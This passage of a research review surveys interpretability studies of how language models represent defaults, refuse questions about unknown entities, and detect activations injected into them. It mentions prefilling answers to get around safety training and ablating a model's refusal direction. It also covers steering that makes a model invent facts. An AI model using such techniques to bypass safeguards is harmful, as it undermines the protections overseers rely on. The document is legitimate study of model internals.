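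A second experiment tested whether the average state exists only to supply a default prediction. If so, the model should no longer need it once it can store the default elsewhere. Wang trained a smaller version, with 50 million parameters and no separate memory, and gave its decoder a learnable bias. The bias learned the same list of function words, but the average state shrank by only 6%, from 64.5 to 60.3. The average state may have another function, such as keeping the vector's length stable for normalisation, or training may not have strongly favoured removing a second copy of the default.

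Wang trained each model once and did not test how removing the average affects predictions. Until someone runs that test, it is safest to treat the average state as an implicit baseline.

Two states from the same text have a cosine similarity of about 0.65 even when they are 1,500 tokens apart, because both contain the common component. When this component is removed by subtracting the average, the similarity of neighbouring states is 0.31 and falls to about zero within 256 tokens. A nearest-neighbour detector that compared raw states by cosine would therefore score nearly all states as similar.

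### A default refusal that known names switch off

With chat models, the default in question is a whole answer instead of a common token. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal that decides between answering and refusing. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then took sparse autoencoder features from the last token of each name and scored them by how differently they respond:

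$$s_{\mathrm{unknown}} = f_{\mathrm{unknown}} - f_{\mathrm{known}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.85.

The best features worked for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One responds to "Michael Jordan", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The team also checked the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name features were more active on these.

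Interventions on Gemma 2 2B showed that the features affect refusal. Adding the unknown-name feature to the residual stream made the chat model refuse almost every question, even about famous people. Adding the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common and could lead the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. These additions were about twice as large as the residual stream, far outside the normal range, but Ferrando and colleagues also added random features at the same strength as a control. The best evidence is that editing the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction made refusals much rarer.

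The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, which was not trained to refuse. Chat training apparently used a distinction between known and unknown names that the model already had. The features also affect recall directly. The unknown-name feature reduces attention to the name in the later heads that retrieve facts about it. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results.

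In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the default answer is a refusal. A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active on almost any chat prompt, so they stay on unless features for known names or known answers turn them off. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model activates features for Jordan, which inhibit the "can't answer" features, and it replies "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin activates no such inhibiting features, so the model refuses to answer. Artificially strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question makes the model name a sport, apparently at random.

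This arrangement resembles the familiarity hypothesis for image classifiers, because the model refuses when signs of familiarity are missing. Even the unknown-name features in Haiku seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. (The gate features that help language models detect injected activations work in a similar way.)

As the hypothesis predicts, the default refusal can also fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His name is familiar enough to activate some known-answer features, which weaken the refusal even though the model cannot recall a suitable title. Inhibiting those features restores the refusal.

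The circuit is only part of the mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to cause a refusal, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction at layer 25 of a language model that separates invented names from real ones without error, but the model does not use it to refuse questions about invented names. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model gave about 99% probability to an answer beginning with "Nor", copied from the invented name. This copying dominated the part of the activation outside the detecting direction, which was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it. The detecting direction itself lowered the logits of tokens that begin a refusal, so strengthening it would make fabrication more likely. An engineer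 could still read the direction from outside the model and use it as an excellent anomaly detector.

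## Whether language models notice changes made to their activations

If a model could report that something in its activations was out of place, that would be good evidence of an internal baseline. Researchers test this by adding a foreign activation while a model runs and asking whether it detects anything. The text is the same with and without the addition, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the activations.

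To answer reliably, a model also needs something to compare its activations with. Activity associated with oceans is normal in a conversation about sailing but out of place in one about tax. A model that reported this activity only in the tax conversation would have to register, in some form, that its state did not fit the context.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection:

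1. Ask the model to "Tell me about oceans" and record the residual stream at one layer just before it answers. Subtract the average for 100 other words. The difference, $v_c = h_c - \bar h$, is the concept vector for oceans.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
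4. On injection trials, add the vector to the residual stream at the same layer, $h' = h + \alpha v_c$, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials, add nothing.

Another model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model with an "oceans" vector in its residual stream tends to write about oceans. If it wrote about oceans before claiming a detection, it could infer the injection from its own output.

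Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models in the test, succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models claimed a detection in 100 control trials, although the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Most injections failed. The model usually did not report weak ones, and strong ones produced garbled text or answers about little but the concept. In one case it denied the injection while showing its influence: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The model reported no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and at that length it reported 9 out of 100.

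Language models' ability to notice changes made to their activations seems to depend on the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The base models that Lindsey tested often claimed to detect injections on control trials, and none did better with an injection than without one.

### What kind of detector could do this?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that an anomaly detector inside the model could explain its reports of changes to its activations. The detector would become active when activations differed from what was expected in the current context. It might respond only to changes along certain directions, because some concepts are much easier to detect than others.

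A single MLP layer could detect departures from one fixed baseline by using a neuron for each direction. For a direction $v$, a usual activation $\mu$ and a tolerance $\theta$, the neuron might compute

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v\cdot h - (v\cdot\mu + \theta)\big)$$

If $v\cdot\mu$ is 3 and the tolerance is 2, the neuron becomes active when $v\cdot h$ exceeds 5. That 5 is a stored baseline, like the thermostat's 20. But if $v$ represents oceans, $v\cdot h$ might normally be 8 in a conversation about sailing, and the neuron would raise a false alarm. As the paper points out, the real mechanism must be more sophisticated because normal activations depend on the prompt.

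The suggestion is speculative and does not explain why training would produce such a detector. Claude never encountered concept injection during training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

### Making a model accept a word it did not choose

A second experiment gives more direct evidence of a baseline, in this case for the model's own output. Users can sometimes prefill a model's answer by writing the first words themselves. People use this to get around safety training, so a model benefits from recognising words it would not have produced.

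Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

The model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using activations from before the answer, which already contain information about the word it was going to produce. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. This left the text unchanged but made the earlier activations suggest "bread".

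With this injection, Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as its intended answer and made up a reason for having thought of it. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and measured how often the model disowned the word under several conditions:

- **No injection.** The model usually disowned the word.
- **The matching concept, before the word.** The model disowned it significantly less often when the injection was in a certain range of layers.
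- **An unrelated concept, before the word.** This condition checked whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In the comparison between models, the matching concept had to reduce disavowals below the rates with no injection and with an unrelated one.
- **The matching concept, after the word.** Injecting it on the tokens of the follow-up question had no similar effect.

The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many of the other models showed it to some degree. Injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting at the layer that worked best in the detection experiment had no effect here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

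Altering the activations that indicate the expected word is the most direct behavioural test of a baseline for expected outputs. It changes the model's verdict in the predicted direction, just as changing the thermostat's setting of 20 changes when the heater comes on. Unlike that setting, the baseline is temporary. The model computes it for one point in one conversation, and the model's weights contain only the procedure for computing and using it.

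One proposed mechanism is an attention head that compares the word in the answer with the word the model was about to produce. A less interesting possibility is that a "bread" vector on the sentence makes the model process the sentence as if it were related to bread, so a fresh guess at the answer would also favour "bread". Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but copying may use different activations. The model's verdict clearly depends on earlier activations as well as the text, but those activations don't necessarily record what the model intended to say.

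### Detecting a change without knowing its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The share of coherent answers that claimed a detection ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% for Qwen3-235B and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the injection layer. There were no such claims in the control trials, although there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

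The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen identified it correctly at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and apples were also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were generally common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected.

This suggests that the models detect that something has changed, then guess what it was. Correct guesses would come mostly from the vector, which pushes the model to talk about its concept. In support of this account, when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but the models mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in middle and late layers. The timing of the guesses also supports it, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer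 and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

A detector that gives no information about an activation's content resembles the fitted detectors described earlier. A Mahalanobis distance of 9, for instance, shows that an activation is unusual but not whether it concerns oceans or bread.

### A signal that fades before the output

Even when a model answers "no" when asked about an injection, its middle layers may contain evidence of it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for such evidence in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected the vector only during the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance, and made the task harder by removing the vector before asking about it. Any later detection had to rely on traces in the model's cache, which stores the vectors its attention heads read from earlier tokens.

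By default, the injection had almost no effect on the answer, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The logit lens showed a much larger effect inside the model. The difference appeared only around layer 48, although the team injected at layers 21 to 42. Around layer 60, the decoded probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, but the signal dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar rise and fall in their larger models. These probabilities are good evidence that a signal exists, but they are a less reliable measure of its strength because the logit lens decodes middle layers only roughly.

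The team then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose only to 0.8%. Asking more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well even without a document. With meaningless filler text added, accuracy on this question reached 84%, averaged over injection and control trials.

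No single prompt works for every model. The explanatory document helped Qwen2.5-72B reach 88.6% accuracy but reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A low detection rate may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the lack of an internal signal.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that information about the concept remains in the model. When they gave the 32-billion-parameter model a numbered list of nine concepts, the logit lens at layer 62 identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". This does not necessarily contradict the finding that models detect changes without identifying their content. Lederman and Mahowald argue that traces of a concept can persist in a network and affect a choice from a list even if the mechanism that detects changes does not use them.

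### Training models to detect injections

Fine-tuning can make language models far more reliable at detecting changes to their activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models with 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the correct concept 71.2% of the time. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the models gave a false alarm on clean inputs in this test.

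Rivera and Africa also worked out what an ideal detector would compute if activations followed a Gaussian distribution. For a known injection direction $v$, it would use the score

$$s = v^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(h' - \mu(x)\big)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the expected activation for prompt $x$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of normal activations. How easily the detector finds an injection depends on $\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, the Mahalanobis length of the added vector $\alpha v$. An injection is therefore easiest to detect in directions where normal activations vary little.

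This detector's baseline depends on context, but it must also be given the direction to check. The trained models seem to share that limitation. Rivera and Africa tested Gemma 2 9B with vectors that other methods had extracted for the same kinds of concept, all scaled to the same average length. Detection depended on how closely the directions of these vectors matched those of the training vectors.

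| How the vector was made | Cosine similarity to the training method's vector | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned a geometric detector for certain directions instead of a general anomaly detector. The failure on principal components is more informative than the result for random vectors, which is partly due to training that included such vectors to teach the model to reject them.

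In Gemma 2 9B, the changes caused by injecting different concepts gradually rotate towards one shared direction. Their average cosine similarity to it rises from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the injection happens, to about 0.75 at layer 41. The model could use that shared direction to detect that something has been injected, but this does not undo the injection's effects. In a test with vectors that push a model towards wrong answers, Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time after training, compared with 14.1% before.

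In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained Gemma 3 27B to detect new injected concepts with 100% accuracy and name them with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone gave only limited help with naming. Neither kind of training helped much with related tasks, such as classifying an injected concept as living or nonliving, or controlling how strongly the model represents a concept. One would expect more transfer if detection relied on a rich model of the network's own processing.

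### Does injection just make "yes" more likely?

An injection could make a model answer "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of "yes" answers did not increase.

*Introspection or entropy?*, an online analysis of 14 open models, argues that this control is too weak. Suppose an injection raises the logit of "yes" by 3 relative to "no". If the logit of "yes" started 1 below that of "no", the probability of "yes" rises from 27% to 88%. If it started 10 below, the probability rises only from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers. The analysis therefore compares the logits directly. Averaged over the models, injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" about as much on factual questions as on the detection question,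 although individual models differed greatly in both directions.

According to the analysis, the injection raises entropy by shrinking the difference between "yes" and "no" towards zero. This makes the model less sure of a confident "no", and also of a confident "yes" to a question such as whether the Earth is round. The vector is still active, and it then makes the model name its concept. In a further test, models were about as likely to report a thought about oceans when the injected concept was unrelated, such as masquerades, as when it was oceans.

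The result about oceans and masquerades fits the finding that models detect a change without knowing its content, so it does not show that they detect nothing. Higher entropy is a more serious objection, but it can't explain everything, because shrinking a negative difference towards zero can raise the probability of "yes" only to 50%. Qwen2.5-72B's 88.6% accuracy implies that its average probability of "yes" after an injection was at least 77%, even if it never gave a false alarm.

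Other controls suggest that a bias towards "yes" explains part of the effect. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself, so Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on layers where it was less likely to do so. Even at one of those layers, an injection made Qwen claim to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, though it claimed to detect injected thoughts more often. In Pearson-Vogel's study, answers to obvious questions barely shifted, but answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 points for the detection question.

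The best way to check that a model isn't just biased towards answering "yes" is to ask where its activations were changed instead of whether they were. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A bias towards "yes" might make the model name a position more often, and higher entropy might make it choose at random, but neither would favour the right position. Averaged over six sets of labels, Gemma 3 12B found the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, compared with 10% for guessing.

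These figures reflect favourable conditions, because the team kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in an earlier round. Llama was also unreliable when nothing had been injected. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

### Could the report bypass the internal state?

If a researcher stimulates neurons that make a model output "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, the model may answer "I am thinking about love" simply because "love" has become the most likely next word. Lindsey asks for a yes-or-no answer first because "yes" does not itself express the injected concept.

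Thompson and colleagues point out that this safeguard can fail. Language models can plan words in advance, and answering "yes" may be the easiest way to start talking about love. In their pilot tests, an untrained model detected fewer injections when asked only for "yes" or "no", as expected if this explanation is right. Lindsey responded by changing the prompt to invite the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detects nothing. Opus 4.1 could then talk about love either way, but it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

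Zou and colleagues' position test is harder to explain by planning, because planning to talk about bread gives a model no reason to answer "6". They also read the answer from the logits for the first output token, before the model had written anything from which it could infer the injection.

### Does the model just find the text odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that experiments with only normal and injected trials cannot show whether a model detects a change to its activations or only that something is unusual. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but its activations are left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too.

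That answer is defensible when the only other option is to report nothing, because the text is meant to plant an idea. A fairer version also offered "text manipulation" as an answer. Llama still performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been changed, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Odd text does not always cause false alarms, however. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok." with an irrelevant word such as "Bread.", and the model still never falsely reported an injection. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models could both name a concept injected over a sentence and copy the sentence word for word, so the injection had not replaced the text. Zou and colleagues found that putting the concept words themselves at the ten positions, with no injection, did not lead models to the right position.

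Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own representations, which a general sense of irregularity does not provide. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection even if the mechanism is an anomaly detector. This dispute matters less for whether networks hold a baseline, because a mechanism that responds to both strange prompts and strange activations would need some standard of what is usual in either case.

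### Detection without a model of normal processing

The standard of normal activity that a model uses to detect changes could be very simple. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that flags a change whenever the length of an activation exceeds a threshold. This rule would detect many injections but contain almost no information about how the network normally works. Thompson and colleagues raise a similar concern about Lindsey's experiments. The most successful injections there multiplied the concept vector by 2 or 4, which may have made the activations abnormally large.

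Models detect random vectors much less well than concept vectors of the same length, so length alone does not explain the results. Random vectors had almost no effect on "yes" answers in Pearson-Vogel's study, and models located them less often than chance in the study by Zou and colleagues. This is also evidence against a general anomaly detector. A random vector usually has components in many directions where normal activations hardly vary, so a Mahalanobis detector would give it a very high score. The models respond mostly to directions that represent concepts, which suggests a collection of narrower detectors.

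A narrow detector still contains a baseline if it has a threshold for how much activity is usual in its direction. It is harder to establish whether that threshold adapts to the context. If it does, an injection of "bread" should be harder to detect in a conversation where bread has already come up. Lederman and Mahowald came close to testing this by making "Bread." the model's opening word. Detection generally became more frequent, by up to 11.4 percentage points in Qwen, but the result is hard to interpret because an unexplained "Bread." is itself out of place. Settling the question requires finding the components that compute the threshold. Researchers have looked for them in Gemma 3 27B, the model studied in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

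## The circuit that detects injected activations

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, gives the most detailed causal account so far of an anomaly detector inside a language model. The model is Gemma 3 27B, an open 62-layer chat model from Google. When a researcher injects a concept, a very large number of features respond and together switch off a much smaller number that make the model answer "No".

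Macar and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts, adding the concept's vector, multiplied by 4, at layer 37. Gemma detected about 38% of the injections and made no false claims on control trials. The latter result depends on details of the prompt, which gives each trial a number. The team used only the numbers 1 to 10 because some others cause false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably makes Gemma claim to detect apples.

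Detection rates varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It always detected garlic and almost always detected trees, but it never detected silk, mirrors or irony. When "irony" was injected, it denied noticing anything and then compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke".

### More than one direction

Whether Gemma detects an injected concept vector depends partly on the vector's component along a single direction and partly on the rest of the vector. Macar and colleagues tested whether detected vectors simply point in a direction that makes Gemma say yes. They subtracted the average vector of rarely detected concepts from that of often detected ones to get the direction that best separates the two averages. When they replaced the component of often detected concepts along this direction with that of a rarely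 detected concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that component and swapped everything else, detection fell to 44.4%.

A single linear direction can't explain all of Gemma's detections. The team took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected, A and B, and injected A − B and B − A separately. Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of the pairs. If Gemma reported an injection whenever $w \cdot v$ exceeded some threshold, the threshold would have to be above zero, since Gemma reports nothing when $v$ is zero. At most one of $v$ and $-v$ could then exceed it. Separate detectors for A and B could detect both injections, because each injection adds one of the two concepts.

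Gemma detected longer concept vectors slightly less often than shorter ones (a correlation of −0.15), which is further evidence against the simple length rule that Singh and colleagues described.

### The layers involved

To find the components responsible, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each attention layer and each MLP after the injection with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of any single attention layer hardly affected detection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into a clean one. Layer 45 stood out again when they injected at layer 29 instead of 37, so its importance does not come from being a fixed distance from the injection.

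Naming the injected concept depends on different layers from detecting the injection. The team measured naming separately by starting Gemma's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting it finish. Detection worked best when they injected in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as they injected closer to the end of the network. This supports the paper's conclusion that the two abilities use largely separate mechanisms, and it fits the behavioural evidence that models can detect a change without identifying its content.

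### Gates and evidence carriers

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to see what the MLPs compute. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding an activation. Each feature has a strength $f$ and a direction $w_{\mathrm{dec}}$ that it adds to the output. Google DeepMind has published transcoders for Gemma with about 262,000 features per layer.

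The team first looked for features that push the answer towards "No". They scored each one by its direct effect on the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No",

$$s_f = f \; w_{\mathrm{dec}} \cdot (u_{\mathrm{Yes}} - u_{\mathrm{No}})$$

where $u_{\mathrm{Yes}}$ and $u_{\mathrm{No}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the two words. The 200 features with the most negative scores are the *gate features*. The top one, feature 9959 of layer 45, is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "I can never say no to him". When someone asks Gemma about injected thoughts and there are none, this feature is strongly active.

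The features in the other group, the *evidence carriers*, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they write to the residual stream in directions that suppress the gates. There are about 441,000 of them, roughly 7% of the features in the layers after the injection. They are most common in layer 38, directly after the injection, while the gates lie in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others respond to many concepts and are active in ordinary text around interjections and informal changes of subject.

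The gates work like the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known names switch off the "can't answer" features. In Gemma, the default is to deny that an injection occurred, and signs of an injection switch off the denial.

### Why the gates need the carriers

A gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the team adds or subtracts more of a concept vector, so plotting activity against injection strength gives an upside-down V.

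No single neuron or transcoder feature that reads the injected vector directly can become less active for both positive and negative injections. Suppose a gate computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(5 - s)$, where $s$ is the strength of the injection along some direction. At $s = 4$ its activity drops from 5 to 1, but at $s = -4$ it rises to 9. To drop in both cases, the gate needs input from earlier features that each respond to one sign of $s$. Let one carrier compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$ and another $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s - 1)$, and let the gate subtract both from 5. At $s = 4$ the carriers give 3 and 0, at $s = -4$ they give 0 and 3, and the gate drops to 2 either way.

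With many directions $v_j$, a simplified version of the circuit is

$$c_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_j \cdot h - \theta_j), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b - \sum_j w_j\, c_j\Big)$$

Each carrier $c_j$ has its own threshold $\theta_j$. The gate $g$ starts at a default level $b$ and becomes less active as the carriers become active. It adds up weak evidence from all of them, so no single carrier has to be decisive.

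### Testing the circuit

Macar and colleagues tested the circuit by editing features. To move a feature from its current strength $F$ to a target $T$, they added $(T - F)\,w_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to the MLP's real output. They call this edit ablation when $T$ is the feature's value without an injection. Ablating a gate therefore restores the high activity that the injection had suppressed, rather than switching the gate off, so detection should fall.

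| Edit | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Injected run, gates reset to their values without an injection | falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Clean run, gates set to their values from an injected run | rises to at most 25.1% |
| Injected run, all carriers reset | falls from 38.6% to 13.8% |
| Clean run, all carriers set to their values from an injected run | rises to about 10.5% |
| Injected run, the 200 features that most promote "Yes" reset | hardly changes |

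Detection evidently depends largely on the gates, since resetting at most 200 of them removes about three quarters of the detections. The gates don't fully explain it, because suppressing them in a clean run produces fewer reports than a real injection does. As the last row shows, Gemma reports an injection mainly because something stops it from answering "No", and the features that directly favour "Yes" contribute very little.

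In tests on six concepts, resetting the carriers also roughly doubled the top gate's activity, from between 1,700 and 2,300 to between 3,800 and 5,950. The team had selected the carriers for their effect on the gate, which weakens this evidence, although resetting weakly connected features left the gate unchanged. The drop in detection is more independent of that selection, but resetting 441,000 features is a very large intervention. Resetting an equal number of random features would show how much of the drop is specific to the carriers.

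The carriers suppressed the gate even for "monuments", a concept that Gemma never reports. So Gemma's middle layers respond to some injections that never affect its answer, apparently because the suppression is too weak. But the top gate's activity correlates only weakly (−0.23) with whether Gemma reports an injection.

A different method led to the same gate. For each feature with activation $A$, the team multiplied its sensitivity to the injection strength $s$ by its influence on the output measure $L$:

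$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} \cdot \frac{\partial A}{\partial s}$$

This finds features that both respond to the injection and affect the answer, whereas many features do only one. Averaging over injection strengths from zero to full, the team found that the layer 45 MLP contributed more than any other MLP and that feature 9959 was a major node in the path from an injected "bread" to the answer.

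### Which stage of training produces it

The base version of Gemma 3 27B cannot detect injected activations. Its answers were positive for an injection on 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output had no special effect in this model.

To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. This version still made many false claims. The first version that could tell injection trials from control trials was the next one, trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

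$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

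The team then did its own short training runs from the supervised version, using 5,000 pairs of answers. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate. A negative figure means the model claimed to detect an injection more often when there was none than when there was one.

| Further training of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection minus false positives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
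| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the frozen copy | −15.6 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also compares the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |

The benefit seems to come from comparing good and bad answers, since imitating the good ones alone doesn't help. The subject of the answers matters much less. Training only on mathematics gave +7.8, and training only on multilingual data gave +14.9.

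Macar and colleagues did not identify why learning to prefer better answers about mathematics would help a model notice injections. A large part of the change is that the false claims disappear. DPO may mainly teach the model to say "No" by default, so that a signal that was already present can visibly affect its answers.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports a possible parallel in OLMo 2 32B. During DPO, the model became much more likely to make choices that matched a hidden positive or negative state, although the direction representing that state had hardly changed since pretraining.

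In Gemma, however, the gates seem to develop after pretraining, because the upside-down V is much weaker in the base model. But the team applied transcoders trained on the chat model to both versions, and those transcoders may describe the base model poorly.

DPO also explains only a small part of Gemma's ability. Applying it to the base model gave +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat model, so Google's training must include something else that matters. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning does teach small models to locate injections when the training examples consist of exactly that task.

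### Two ways to get more detections

Chat training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which could hide detections. Macar and colleagues therefore removed Gemma's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. At an injection strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Removing a refusal direction also helped to some extent in four other models, but removing a random direction generally did not. The gates kept their upside-down V pattern after the removal, so they are not just part of the refusal mechanism.

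The second method was to train a single bias vector, added to the output of one MLP on every input. The training examples came from 400 concepts. After an injection, the target response was "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and the concept's name; otherwise, it was a denial. On 100 new concepts, a vector at layer 29 raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of detecting and correctly naming the concept by 54.7 points, still without a false positive.

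A vector that is the same on every trial can't contain information about whether there was an injection. That information must already be in Gemma's activations, and the vector only makes Gemma more likely to use it in its answer. For example, suppose Gemma reports an injection when its evidence exceeds 5, and the evidence is 3 after an injection and 0 otherwise. If the vector adds 3 to both values, they become 6 and 3, and Gemma reports every injection without false alarms.

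The trained vector seems to do something like this. According to the logit lens, it contains a general push towards "yes". With the vector in place, the top gate is suppressed and features in the last few layers contribute more to the answer.

The vector did not make Gemma better at monitoring itself in general. Gemma's answers became about half as long on several tests, and it became worse at two related tasks:

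- **Recognising words it did not write.** When the researchers put words into Gemma's earlier answers, it noticed 16.1% of the time with the vector and 36.3% without it.
- **Admitting the use of hints.** On one set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma mentioned a hint that had changed its answer 21.5% of the time with the vector and 37.5% without it. On a harder set, the rate fell from 44.6% to 19.4%.

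The results fit better with separate circuits that each support one narrow ability, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls the most prosaic explanation, than with one general record of Gemma's normal processing. If Gemma had such a record, a vector that made it more accessible should have helped with foreign words too.

### Attention heads, and the limits of transcoders

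Zou and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a separately trained model, so its features may not match the units in which Gemma computes. The edits still change the real MLP's output, but a different transcoder might divide the same computation into different gates and carriers. The finding about the layer 45 MLP does not depend on transcoders.

Zou and colleagues avoided the problem by studying the attention heads of the three smaller models in their position test. They searched for the set of 32 heads in the middle layers that best controls whether the model names any position. Restoring these heads to their values from a clean run made the models answer "none" far more often after an injection. One or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When they combined the values of the 32 heads from an injection at one token with those of the later heads from an injection at another,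 the models named the second token in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

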